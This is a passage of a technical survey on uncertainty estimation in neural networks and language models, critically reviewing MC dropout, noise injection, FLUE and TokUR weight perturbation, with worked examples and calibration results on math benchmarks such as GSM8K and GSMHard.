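The dropout rate in MC dropout doesn't have to be arbitrary. Engineers can try several rates and keep the one whose variance best matches the errors on held-out data, and Verdoja and Kyrki cite methods that learn the rate during training. In the one-layer network, tuning the rate works for uncertainty about an average. For 3,200 examples with a standard deviation of 10, the variance of the average, $\sigma^2/n$, is 0.031, and a dropout rate of about 0.135 gives the same variance.

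Tuning helps less with the faulty thermometer. Raising the variance to 4, roughly the squared error, would take a dropout rate of about 96%. We would also need correct readings to know that the variance should be 4, and with those we could correct the prediction instead. In a larger network, a single rate can match the average size of the errors without matching how they vary across inputs. Foong and colleagues proved this for the gap in a network with one hidden layer.

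Other evidence favors the method. Gal and Ghahramani compared it with two earlier approximations to Bayesian inference on ten standard datasets, including ones on house prices and concrete strength. They scored each method by the logarithm of the probability density it gave to the true values, and dropout scored best on all ten. On Boston house prices it scored −2.46, against −2.57 for the better of the two earlier methods and −2.59 for the same network with a dropout rate of zero.

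These scores are only indirect evidence for dropout variance, because they also depend on the accuracy of the predictions and on the constant for noise in the data, which Gal and Ghahramani tuned on validation data. Dropout reduced the typical error on Boston house prices from 3.07 to 2.97, so the better score doesn't come entirely from the variance.

A more general defence of dropout variance is that toy networks are too simple to show whether it ranks answers usefully. A one-layer network with no input can't be more uncertain about one question than another. In a large network, the inputs that produce big errors may also be the ones whose outputs vary more between passes. Dropout variance could then have a good AUROC even if it captured only 1% of the squared error. The mathematics rules out detecting a shared error from the passes alone, but how common such errors are has to be measured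 for each model and task.

### A cough detector with confident errors

Dropout did poorly in one such measurement, published in October 2026. In *SECURE-AI*, Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested an audio model that classifies recordings as coughs or other sounds. They ran 20 dropout passes per recording and ranked the recordings by the entropy of the average probability, not by variance. This entropy is highest when the average is 0.5, whether the passes disagree or all give 0.5.

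Wrong answers had a lower average entropy (0.451) than right ones (0.571). Keeping only the half of the recordings with the lowest entropy therefore cut accuracy from 78.2% to 60.4%, whereas a useful measure would have raised it. The part of the entropy that comes from disagreement between passes was close to zero for both right and wrong answers.

The reversed ranking needs confirmation because some of the figures are inconsistent. The classifier's average confidence was about 95%, so with two classes its average entropy could be at most 0.21. Yet Solkhan and colleagues report that the dropout averages stayed close to the original predictions. They also found that keeping only the half of predictions with the highest temperature-scaled confidence raised accuracy by more than 11 points, although temperature scaling can't change the order of two-class confidences.

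A better signal came from the model's embedding, the list of numbers that its second-to-last layer computes for each recording. Solkhan and colleagues measured how far each embedding lay from those of correctly detected coughs. Among the recordings the model labelled as coughs, this distance separated real coughs from false alarms with an AUROC of 0.86. But the cut-off that worked best on the validation half of the data gave an F1 score, which reflects both false alarms and missed coughs, of 82% there and only 34% on the test half. The correctly detected coughs in the validation half had also defined the reference point for measuring distance, so they lay closer to it than new coughs did.

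## Switching dropout on in trained language models

The Bayesian argument for MC dropout depends on the network having been trained with dropout. Most large language models probably weren't, because developers have largely stopped using dropout in pretraining. Some researchers have switched it on in these models anyway, and others have looked for different ways to perturb a trained model.

### Why pretraining dropped dropout

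Dropout is meant to reduce overfitting, which mostly comes from training on the same examples many times. Developers usually pretrain a large language model on so much text that each passage is used only once, which leaves little opportunity to memorize.

Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, trace the decline of dropout. The usual rate was 0.5 when the technique appeared in 2012. It was 0.3 in the original transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and 0.1 in the early language models BERT, GPT-2 and T5. Meta does not report using any dropout in LLaMA, its family of open models.

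Liu, Bauer and Manning trained models from scratch with and without dropout to test whether omitting it helps. They trained BERT, which fills in missing words, with dropout rates of 0 and 0.1. They also trained Pythia, which predicts the next token as chat models do, at 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, with dropout rates of 0 and 0.3. Another version of Pythia had dropout only for the first 35% of training.

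The models trained without dropout were better at predicting text they hadn't seen. The Pythia models trained without it were also better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and BERT trained without it was better at answering questions about a passage. Using dropout only early in training was worse than not using it at all. In the larger Pythia model, a dropout rate of 0.15 did less harm than 0.3.

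These models are small by current standards, but the results match what developers of larger models already do. The results don't prove that a given chat model was never trained with dropout, because developers can use it in later stages of training. Liu, Bauer and Manning themselves used it when they fine-tuned BERT, because fine-tuning repeats the same examples several times.

They also suggest that dropout makes a network store several independent copies of a fact. As evidence, they found that one fact-editing method worked better on BERT models trained without dropout, though a second method showed no difference. If they are right, a model trained without dropout has fewer spare copies, so switching off random units could do more damage to the facts it stores.

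### Multiplication under dropout

Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024) applied MC dropout to Llama 2 and Mistral-7B in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic Tasks*. These open models date from 2023, so the results are weak evidence of how well current models do arithmetic, but the use of dropout raises a question that still matters.

Each prompt contained two solved multiplications and a new one, which the model had to answer without showing any working. The researchers set the dropout rate to 0.1 and always took the most probable token, so dropout was the only source of randomness. They ran each problem 100 times and counted how often a given digit came out right.

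One problem was 592 × 392 = 232,064. Both sizes of Llama 2 got the first digit right with high confidence, although it is harder to work out than the last digit. The first digit of a product can depend on every digit of the numbers being multiplied. For example, the square of 31,622,776,601,683,793,319 begins with 9, but the square of the next whole number begins with 1. Gambardella and colleagues think the models probably used a shortcut, such as rounding the problem to 600 × 400 = 240,000.

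The last digit requires only 2 × 2 = 4, yet both models produced it in only about 20% of the runs. When the prompt supplied the first five digits, the share of correct last digits doubled for the 7-billion-parameter model and more than tripled for the 13-billion-parameter one. The same pattern appeared in averages over ten problems that multiplied two five-digit numbers:

| Model | First digit | Last digit | Last digit, earlier digits supplied |
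|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Llama 2-13B | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.55 |

A random digit would be right 10% of the time, so without help the Llama models did hardly better than guessing.

The rise is odd because the last digit doesn't depend on the earlier ones. Gambardella and colleagues suggest that a model's internal state differs after wrong digits, making further wrong digits more likely. In the 592 × 392 example, the rise may also be partly due to answers that were too short. The most common output in sixth place was the marker that ends the answer, so the models often stopped after five digits, perhaps partly because both solved examples in the prompt had five-digit answers. A run that wrote 23264 would have ended in the right digit but still counted as a failure, because it had nothing in sixth place. Supplying the first five digits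 rules out that mistake.

The measure that Gambardella and colleagues call confidence is the share of runs that give the correct digit, which is the accuracy of a single run. A score of 0.13 means that 87% of the runs were wrong. Those runs could have given many different digits, or they could have agreed strongly on an error by all giving the same wrong digit. The averages don't distinguish these cases, so they can't show whether agreement between dropout passes indicates a correct answer.

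### Did Llama 2 and Mistral learn with dropout?

Gambardella and colleagues say that MC dropout is only valid for models trained with dropout, and that they don't know whether Llama 2 and Mistral were. They infer that both were, because both still wrote sensible text at a dropout rate of 0.1, and they think only a model trained with dropout can be this robust. Google's Gemma, by contrast, produced nonsense and didn't answer with numbers.

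This inference is weak because a network can also tolerate a disturbance that wasn't part of its training. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, say that the LLaMA family has no dropout layers. They nevertheless dropped 1% of the outputs of the upper MLP blocks, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. Accuracy on a set of commonsense questions fell from 70.1% to 67.5%, so the model got worse but still answered most questions correctly. When they added small random numbers to those outputs instead, accuracy was 70.8%, although the model hadn't been trained with that kind of noise either.

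A 1% rate in some layers is much milder than the 10% that Gambardella and colleagues used, so this experiment doesn't refute them directly. But it shows that sensible output under a disturbance is poor evidence about how a model was trained. Nonsensical output is also poor evidence, because a relative of BERT, described below, fell to chance at a dropout rate of 0.1, the usual rate for training models of that type.

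Neither Meta nor Mistral has publicly confirmed that it trained these models with dropout, and what researchers say about LLaMA suggests otherwise. Llama 2, at least, was probably trained without it.

### Sensitivity to damage

Training a network with dropout minimizes the average error over many versions of it, each missing different units, and so pushes all of them to fit the data. We can then try to read the spread between their outputs as disagreement among plausible models, although the previous section showed that this reading can be badly wrong. Training without dropout pushes only the complete network to fit the data. If we then switch dropout on, the spread measures how sensitive the output is to removing units.

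A small example shows the difference. Suppose that two networks both give the correct output of 10, each by adding the contributions of two units. In the first network the contributions are 5 and 5, and in the second they are 110 and −100. If each unit has a 90% chance of surviving, the variance of the output is

$$\text{Var}[f] = 0.9 \times 0.1 \times (c_1^2 + c_2^2)$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the two contributions. This gives a standard deviation of about 2 for the first network and 45 for the second. Training with dropout would have steered away from the second network, because its variance adds to the training error. Ordinary training sees two networks that fit equally well. The much larger spread of the second comes from how it arrives at 10, and not from having less evidence for that answer.

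Sensitivity to damage might still help to predict errors. If a small disturbance changes an answer, the model may have had little support for it. But this is a guess about how networks behave, and the only way to check it is to compare the spread with whether the answers are right.

It isn't enough to show that the spread varies. *Distilling What Matters* (2026) addresses the worry that dropout variance might collapse to a constant in models that had no meaningful dropout in training. The researchers forced a dropout rate of 0.1 on two older models, GPT2-XL and OPT-2.7B, and made three passes over each of 500 sequences. They measured disagreement with a quantity called BALD:

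$$\text{BALD} = H[\bar p] - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H[p_t]$$

Here $p_t$ is the set of token probabilities from pass $t$, $\bar p$ is their average over the $T$ passes, and $H$ is entropy, which is higher when the probability is spread over more tokens. BALD is zero only if all the passes give the same probabilities.

BALD was above zero for all 500 sequences in both models. This result is easy to get, because removing random units changes the output of almost any network at least slightly. GPT-2 is also an easy case because, unlike some language models, it was trained with dropout. The check shows that there is a signal but doesn't compare it with errors.

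### Nineteen small models

Caiado and Hahsler ran a broader test in *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference* (March 2026). They fine-tuned 19 transformers on 800 true-or-false items and tested them on another 200. Half the items paired a factual question with a right or wrong answer, and half paired the start of an everyday scene with a right or wrong ending.

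They then made 100 passes over the test items in each of five settings: no dropout, a rate of 0.1 everywhere, 0.6 in the attention layers (which combine information from different tokens), 0.6 in the MLP blocks, and 0.6 in both. At the ordinary rate of 0.1, ten of the 19 models were less accurate than with dropout off. These five lost the most:

| Model | Accuracy, dropout off | Accuracy, rate 0.1 | Standard deviation across passes, rate 0.1 |
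|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base-SQuAD2 | 0.735 | 0.497 | 0.031 |
| ALBERT-base-v2 | 0.640 | 0.489 | 0.034 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 0.800 | 0.700 | 0.016 |
| ELECTRA-base | 0.735 | 0.673 | 0.019 |
| SpanBERT-base | 0.745 | 0.701 | 0.014 |

The first model, a relative of BERT specialized for answering questions about a passage, fell to chance accuracy on a two-way task. If a model's answers to 200 two-way items were random, its accuracy would vary between passes with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25/200} \approx 0.035$. The top two models come close to that, so dropout seems to have made their answers nearly random. Variance is unlikely to identify the doubtful answers of such a model.

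The measured accuracy losses may be somewhat larger than those MC dropout would cause. Caiado and Hahsler scored each pass separately and then averaged the scores, whereas MC dropout averages the outputs first and makes one prediction from the result. Averaging first often cancels some of the errors of single passes. Dropout also may not have been completely off in the comparison setting, because ALBERT's accuracy still varied between passes there.

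Caiado and Hahsler also conclude that dropout harms memory much more than reasoning, but their results don't show that reasoning is robust. With the rate at 0.6 everywhere, average accuracy fell from 0.804 to 0.533 on the factual items but only from 0.508 to 0.497 on the everyday scenes. Accuracy on the scenes started at about chance, so it had almost no room to fall.

The largest of the 19 models has about 355 million parameters, so the results may not hold for models hundreds of times larger. The study measures stability, meaning how much a model's accuracy changes between passes. GPT-Neo-125M's accuracy had a standard deviation of zero, but Caiado and Hahsler point out that a model can be consistently wrong. They didn't test whether models were wrong more often on the items where their answers varied most, so the results don't show whether this variation is a good measure of confidence.

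### Adding noise instead of removing units

Since the LLaMA models have no dropout layers, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues looked for a gentler disturbance. Their method, noise injection, works as follows:

1. Draw a list of random numbers between zero and a small maximum, such as 0.07.
2. Add it to the MLP outputs in roughly the top third of the model's layers, using the same list for every token of one answer.
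3. Let the model write the answer at a temperature of 0.5.
4. Repeat with new random numbers until there are ten answers.
5. Calculate the entropy of the final answers, which is zero if all ten agree and grows as they spread out.

They used this entropy to predict whether the most common of the ten answers was wrong, and compared it with the entropy from ordinary sampling at the same temperature. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, noise raised AUROC from 0.765 to 0.827 for Llama-3.2-3B. All six models they tested improved on GSM8K, by 0.02 to 0.07. The gains were 0.01 to 0.03 on commonsense questions and at most 0.02 on trivia, where one model didn't improve. They suggest noise helps more on math because its effects build up over a long chain of reasoning.

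The improvement doesn't seem to come merely from more randomness. In tests on Llama 2-7B, raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1.0 without noise left AUROC about the same, but adding noise at temperature 0.8 increased it. Part of the improvement depends on tuning the noise strength separately for each model and question set, using validation data. With a single setting for Llama-3.2-3B, scaled to the size of the model's activations, AUROC on GSM8K rose only to 0.799.

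Liu, Pourreza and colleagues describe the noisy models as samples from an approximate Bayesian posterior. But they chose the range of the noise based on its results rather than deriving it from the training data, so the objection to dropout applies here too. The noise is also never negative, which puts the trained model at the edge of the range rather than in the middle. Noise centered on zero worked almost as well on the commonsense questions (0.723 against 0.728). The case for the method therefore rests on its AUROC, which supports it better than a Bayesian label would.

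### Imitating dropout in a single pass

Ten full answers take about ten times as much computation as one. *FLUE* (Gao, Gong and colleagues, 2025) is designed to avoid this extra computation by getting many random outputs from one forward pass. Neighboring upper layers of a language model often have similar hidden states. FLUE mixes the hidden states of a group of these layers in random proportions and turns each mixture into a prediction for the next token. The spread of these predictions gives an uncertainty for each token, and a second, trained model combines the token uncertainties into a score for the whole answer.

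Gao and colleagues argue that FLUE approximates MC dropout. They prove that the two agree in a limit where the layers become identical and the mixing proportions become equal, but in that limit every mixture is the same, so there is no spread to measure. Their next step, from dropout to Bayesian inference, compares only the averages of the two sets of samples. The proof therefore gives little reason to think that FLUE's spread matches dropout's.

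The method still did well in practice. The table compares its AUROC, averaged over eight open models, with that of semantic entropy, which needs several sampled answers.

| Question set | FLUE | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.808 | 0.767 |
| Natural Questions | 0.775 | 0.751 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.800 | 0.754 |
| SVAMP (math) | 0.770 | 0.869 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 0.807 | 0.867 |

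Averaged over all five sets, the two methods are nearly equal (0.79 and 0.80), but in a timing test FLUE took 15 minutes and semantic entropy took 76. FLUE did much worse on the newest model in the comparison, LLaMA 3.1 8B, with an average AUROC of 0.64 against 0.81 for semantic entropy. FLUE's AUROC also depends on the trained model that combines the token scores, so we can't tell how much of its success comes from the random mixing.

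### Disturbing the weights

*TokUR* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) adds random noise to weights in the attention layers. The model first writes its answer with its normal weights. Two randomly altered versions then each compute next-token probabilities at every position in that answer. At each position, the entropy of the two versions' average probabilities minus the average of their entropies equals BALD, which Zhang and colleagues call epistemic uncertainty. The answer's score is the sum of this quantity over all its tokens.

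Zhang and colleagues set the noise strength to 0.1. Above about 0.2, the measured uncertainty rose sharply, which they attribute to the weights moving too far from their trained values.

On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the score had an AUROC of 0.797 for Llama-3.2-1B, against 0.554 for the model's ordinary token log-probabilities. The comparison is lopsided, though, because it adds up the new score over all the tokens but averages the log-probabilities per token. A sum grows with the length of the answer, and on these problems longer answers are more often wrong. An additional experiment in the paper separates the two effects for the same model:

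| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K | DeepScaleR (harder problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight noise, summed | 0.797 | 0.718 | 0.829 |
| Log-probability, summed | 0.794 | 0.737 | 0.826 |
| Answer length alone | 0.763 | 0.657 | 0.787 |
| Weight noise, averaged per token | 0.616 | 0.660 | 0.621 |
| Log-probability, averaged per token | 0.554 | 0.690 | 0.538 |

When both scores are sums, weight noise has almost no advantage over log-probabilities, which are computed without any noise. Preferring short answers does nearly as well on the two harder sets. When both scores are averages, weight noise is clearly better on the harder sets and slightly worse on GSM8K. Weight noise therefore seems to add some information about hard problems, but far less than the first comparison suggests.

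The scores also helped somewhat in choosing between answers. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each MATH500 problem, averaged the scores per token so that length wouldn't decide the choice, and kept the top tenth, which in practice meant one answer. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model got 28.3% of the problems right with weight noise and 26.4% with log-probabilities. The 8-billion-parameter model got 52.4% and 50.9%.

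## Dropout confidence on mathematics questions

The strongest results for dropout as a source of confidence in language models come from mathematics word problems. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) turned the disagreement between dropout passes into a confidence from 0 to 1. They compared it with five other scores, including P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true. On the hardest of their three question sets, dropout had the lowest ECE for all five models.

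### Rescoring a finished answer

The five open models have 3 to 8 billion parameters. Two belong to the Llama family and two to the Qwen family, and the fifth is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to reason. The test questions were 1,319 problems from GSM8K, 300 from a similar set called SVAMP, and 400 from GSMHard, which keeps the problems of GSM8K but gives them much larger numbers. The method has four steps:

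1. The model writes its reasoning and its final answer with dropout off.
2. The software keeps this text fixed and switches dropout on.
3. The model makes several passes over the text, with different units missing each time. At each token of the final answer, every pass gives its own probabilities for what that token should be, given the reasoning before it.
4. A formula measures how far the passes disagree at each answer token and converts this into a confidence.

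The passes generate no new text, so the method takes much less computation than the noise injection in the previous section, which needed ten complete answers. Ma and colleagues found that the measured disagreement levels off after about five passes, so the extra computation is about that of five passes over the text.

Dropout was turned on wherever each model's software supports it. The Llama models were probably not trained with dropout, so disagreement between dropout runs may reflect how sensitive a model is to having parts of it disabled more than what it doesn't know.

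### BALD with five passes

BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement) measures disagreement between passes as the entropy of their average probabilities minus the average entropy of the single passes. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) introduced it in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* to choose which examples a person should label next. They wanted examples on which each plausible version of a model is confident but the versions contradict each other, because a label would rule some versions out.

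Ma and colleagues calculate BALD at each answer token $j$, subtract it from 1, replace any negative result with 0, and average over the $n$ tokens of the answer:

$$c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max(0,\ 1 - \text{BALD}_j)$$

Suppose the answer is a single token with two possible values, and we make five passes. The table gives entropies in nats, which use natural logarithms.

| The five passes | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | BALD | Confidence |
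|---|---|---|---|---|
| All give 0.98 to the same token | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0 | 1 |
| Three give 0.9 to one token, two give 0.9 to the other | 0.680 | 0.325 | 0.355 | 0.645 |
| All give 0.5 to each token | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, the confidence is 1 whether the shared token is right or wrong, because nothing in the passes depends on the true answer. The one-layer network had the same problem. In the second row, the average probabilities are 0.58 and 0.42, which have a much higher entropy than any single pass. The difference in entropy measures how much the passes disagree.

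The third row shows a separate weakness. Every pass gives every answer the same probability, so the passes don't differ and the confidence is again 1. BALD is designed to subtract this shared uncertainty because a new label would not settle which version of the model is right. That makes sense for choosing examples to label, but an estimate of the chance that an answer is right then leaves out information that a single pass already provides.

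The conversion to confidence is also arbitrary. Measuring BALD in bits instead of nats would make it 0.51 in the second row and lower the confidence from 0.645 to 0.49. Averaging over tokens also understates disagreement about a single token. If an answer has four tokens and the passes disagree about only one of them, as in the second row, the confidence is 0.91, although one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong. Ma and colleagues also tried two conversions that scale BALD by the number of plausible tokens, but they chose the simplest version because the others needed even more settings.

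### Where dropout wins and where it loses

The table gives the ECE of four of the scores for each model on GSMHard and GSM8K. "Answer tokens" and "whole response" are average token probabilities from the original run, so they require no extra runs.

| Model and question set | Accuracy | Answer tokens | Whole response | P(True) | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 0.350 | 0.622 | 0.457 | 0.333 | 0.152 |
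| Llama-3.2-3B, GSMHard | 0.258 | 0.725 | 0.636 | 0.251 | 0.078 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, GSMHard | 0.320 | 0.637 | 0.588 | 0.634 | 0.102 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSMHard | 0.810 | 0.190 | 0.144 | 0.183 | 0.028 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSMHard | 0.701 | 0.298 | 0.266 | 0.285 | 0.188 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.824 | 0.166 | 0.053 | 0.097 | 0.149 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 0.775 | 0.218 | 0.124 | 0.055 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, GSM8K | 0.650 | 0.304 | 0.253 | 0.315 | 0.168 |
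| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 0.958 | 0.042 | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 0.938 | 0.062 | 0.035 | 0.062 | 0.061 |

On GSMHard, the advantage of dropout is too large to be chance. For Llama-3.1-8B, the 95% intervals run from 0.118 to 0.203 for dropout and from 0.294 to 0.381 for P(True). Dropout has the lowest ECE for only the DeepSeek model on GSM8K, and for none of the models on SVAMP. The DeepSeek figures are less reliable than the others because that model learned to put its final answer in a box, while the grading program looked for it after a different marker. Some of the answers marked wrong may have been correct but in the wrong format.

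The average over the whole response had a lower ECE than the average over the answer tokens in all 15 combinations of model and question set. When Ma and colleagues plotted the whole-response average as Llama-3.1-8B's responses to GSM8K progressed, it started out similar for right and wrong responses, then drifted up for the right ones and down for the wrong ones. The signal seems to come from many small differences in probability across the reasoning.

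Such signals can simply reflect response length, however. In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) examined a related score using 16 responses by a small reasoning model to each of 500 mathematics problems. The score is the lowest average token confidence in any 2,048-token window of a response. Ranking the responses by length alone worked at least as well, and the score carried no information about correctness once Mallappa accounted for length. Longer responses have more windows and so more chances of a low average. A plain average over the whole response doesn't have this built-in bias, but Ma and colleagues didn't compare it with length.

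Another version of P(True) puts the verification question directly after the original response, so the model doesn't have to process the earlier text again. This cut the number of tokens to process by 88% on average and gave an equal or lower ECE in 10 of the 15 cases. For Llama-3.1-8B, its ECE was 0.030 on GSM8K, lower than that of dropout or any other score in the table, but 0.465 on GSMHard, higher than the standard version's.

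### Choosing the dropout rate with known answers

Ma and colleagues chose among dropout rates of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 separately for each model and question set, using 100 questions that they kept out of the final test. The chosen rate always had the lowest ECE and the lowest Brier score on those questions. Calculating either metric requires knowing which answers are right, so they used correctness labels to tune dropout but not to produce the other scores in the table.

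The help mattered a great deal. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on the tuning questions:

| Dropout rate | ECE on GSM8K | ECE on GSMHard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.159 | 0.308 |
| 0.15 | 0.510 | 0.143 |
| 0.20 | 0.576 | 0.141 |

Dropout's ECE on GSMHard would have been about 0.31, hardly better than P(True)'s, if the team had used the dropout rate that worked best on GSM8K. The rate that worked best on GSMHard would have produced very poor calibration on GSM8K.

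A higher dropout rate makes the passes disagree more, which lowers confidence. *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reports the same effect on BALD in a language model. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B is right about 82% of the time, so overconfidence can account for at most about 0.18 of its ECE of 0.576. Most of the error must come from confidence that is too low. On GSMHard, the model is right only 35% of the time, so low confidence is roughly correct. A method that gave every answer a confidence of about 0.3 would produce a similar pattern.

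Ma and colleagues suggest that harder questions may need a higher dropout rate to produce useful variation. But the tuning results would look much the same if the higher rate just lowered confidence on both right and wrong answers. ECE was 0.141 on the 100 tuning questions and 0.152 on the test questions, so the low value is not an accident of the tuning set.

### Using the labels on ordinary probabilities

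Anyone with labelled questions can also use them to correct a score that needs no extra passes. Ma and colleagues applied isotonic regression to the average answer-token probability, the most overconfident score in the table. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSMHard, this lowered the score's ECE from 0.622 to 0.064, compared with 0.152 for dropout. The corrected probabilities had a lower ECE than dropout in 14 of 15 cases. The exception was Qwen3-8B on GSMHard, where dropout had an ECE of 0.028 and the corrected probabilities 0.034.

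The comparison isn't quite equal, because isotonic regression used all the calibration questions (919 for GSMHard), while the choice of dropout rate used 100. But Ma and colleagues found that 50 questions brought most of the benefit in many settings. GSMHard needed fewer questions than the easier sets because a random sample of hard questions contains more confident errors to learn from.

They also applied isotonic regression to the dropout confidence itself. On the same GSMHard case, ECE fell only from 0.152 to 0.122. The remaining error is surprisingly high, since giving every test question a confidence equal to the accuracy on the calibration questions should have come within a few percentage points of the test accuracy. The paper doesn't explain why the error stayed so high.

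Like a tuned dropout rate, corrections of this kind don't always carry over to other questions. For Llama-3.1-8B's answer-token probabilities, isotonic regression fitted on GSM8K lowered ECE on GSMHard by 0.209, but when it was fitted on GSMHard and applied to GSM8K, it raised ECE from 0.166 to 0.355. This is because the two sets need different amounts of correction. Ma and colleagues fitted temperatures of 1.82 on GSM8K and 2.37 on GSMHard for the same model. The harder set needed a larger reduction in confidence, just as it needed a higher dropout rate, so no single setting suits a user whose questions vary in difficulty.

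### Does dropout separate right answers from wrong ones?

A model can have a low ECE because its confidence stays close to its overall accuracy, as Model A's did in the first section. Ma and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would show whether this happened here, but their Brier scores give some indirect evidence.

For Llama-3.1-8B on GSMHard, dropout's Brier score was 0.252. Always forecasting 35%, the model's accuracy, would score better, at 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.228. Dropout did worse than a constant forecast of the model's accuracy in 13 of the 15 cases. The two exceptions were both for Qwen3-8B, where dropout was better by only 0.006 and 0.001.

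Losing to a constant doesn't prove that dropout ranks answers badly, because miscalibration could be hiding a useful ranking. We can narrow this down with the decomposition of the Brier score from the first section, which rearranges to

$$\text{resolution} = \text{uncertainty} + \text{reliability} - \text{BS}$$

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The ECE is the average gap, so reliability is at least the ECE squared and at most the ECE times the largest gap in any bin. Ma and colleagues report a largest gap of 0.424, so with an ECE of 0.152, reliability lies between 0.152² = 0.023 and 0.152 × 0.424 = 0.064. If we ignore differences within bins, dropout's resolution on this case is between about 0 and 0.04, compared with 0.228 for a perfect separation of right from wrong answers.

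The same calculation gives a resolution between 0.03 and 0.06 for the joint probability of the whole response, adjusted for length by taking the $n$-th root. This score needs no extra passes or tuning. Its ECE is more than twice dropout's (0.320), but it probably separates right from wrong answers at least as well.

Correcting the answer-token probabilities doesn't always produce a useful ranking either. For Llama-3.1-8B, the temperature-scaled probabilities had Brier scores of 0.219 on GSMHard and 0.134 on GSM8K, slightly better than constant predictions (0.228 and 0.145). For Qwen3-4B, the scaled probabilities did no better than a constant on either set. That model gave nearly every answer a probability close to 1, which left little basis for ranking the answers.

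The closest direct evidence on discrimination comes from Zhang and colleagues, who add noise to the model's weights and sum BALD over each finished response. With Llama-3.1-8B, BALD had an AUROC of 0.783 on GSM8K and 0.829 on the harder MATH500. The average entropy of the single passes, which BALD subtracts, did about as well, at 0.810 and 0.824. DeepConf, a score based on token confidence without noise, reached 0.833 on GSM8K but only 0.719 on MATH500.

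These results show that disturbing a model can give a useful ranking on mathematics, though some of that usefulness comes from response length, as the previous section explained. They also suggest that disagreement has no special advantage over the uncertainty that every pass shares. The results don't transfer directly to the dropout method, which measures disagreement only at the end of the reasoning.

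### What the passes can see when the reasoning is fixed

Suppose a problem requires 4,613 × 27, which is 124,551, but the model writes 124,451 in its reasoning and repeats it as its final answer. The input to each dropout pass over the final answer already contains the wrong number, so the model only has to copy it and doesn't repeat the multiplication. Unless dropout is strong enough to disrupt copying, the passes will agree on 124,451, BALD will be close to 0 and the confidence will be close to 1.

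Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025) set out the underlying problem in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*. The probability that a model gives an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is an average over all the chains of reasoning $r$ it might write:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_r p(y \mid x, r)\, p(r \mid x)$$

If the model makes the slip in 40% of its attempts and then copies the wrong number 99% of the time, the wrong answer has a probability of about 0.4. Once the model has made the slip, the probability of the wrong answer at the answer tokens is 0.99. Dropout at those tokens measures how stable that 0.99 is, not whether the model would write the same reasoning again.

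Li and colleagues compared the average answer-token probability with the agreement among five newly sampled answers on nine open models, using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. On GSM8K, token probability had an ECE of 0.494, almost the 0.50 of a model that is always certain, while agreement had an ECE of 0.289. Agreement also separated right from wrong answers better, with an AUROC of 0.664 versus 0.609 on GSM8K and 0.795 versus 0.742 on a set of competition problems. Sampling new reasoning therefore revealed some uncertainty that the token probabilities did not reflect.

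Experiments on other models show how strongly earlier text can commit a model to an answer. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) describes a test in which a model that reads both pictures and text answered a question after reasoning about it, then had to do so again with its earlier reasoning and answer still in its input. After one round, the probability of its answer rose to nearly 1. On questions about pictures, the final probability of the predicted answer tended to be higher when the reasoning mentioned that answer more often, even when it was wrong.

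In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), researchers inserted a mistake into a model's reasoning and let the model continue from there. When the faulty reasoning led to a number that wasn't among the answer options, the model often still followed it, choosing the option closest to that number.

How well a model can recover from a mistake may depend on where the mistake is. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) tested this idea. If a model miscopies a number from the question, the original is still there to contradict it. By the time the model writes its final answer, though, a wrong number has usually appeared several times in the reasoning, and the repetition looks like evidence that it is right.

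Models sometimes correct a mistake as they continue a solution. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) tested this by taking the first 100 tokens of a model's solution, having another model insert an error such as a misplaced decimal point, and letting the first model finish. The models sometimes still reached the right answer on GSM8K and MATH-500. Dropout passes over a finished response don't allow for this correction, because the rest of the reasoning is already written.

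Dropout at the answer tokens could still help when the reasoning leaves the conclusion unclear. If it contains two competing totals, for example, the passes might copy different ones. But if the reasoning makes one early error and then leads clearly to a single answer, the passes have only that answer to copy. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't capture uncertainty over alternative lines of reasoning. Running dropout while the model writes would capture some of it, but would require generating a full response for every pass.

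## Wrong answers that a model repeats in every sample

Sampling complete new answers shows whether a model would reach the same result again, which dropout passes over a finished answer can't. An uncertain model tends to give different answers, so agreement between samples is usually a sign that the answer is correct. But a model can repeat the same wrong answer in every sample, and a measure based on disagreement then gives that answer the highest possible confidence.

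### Semantic entropy step by step

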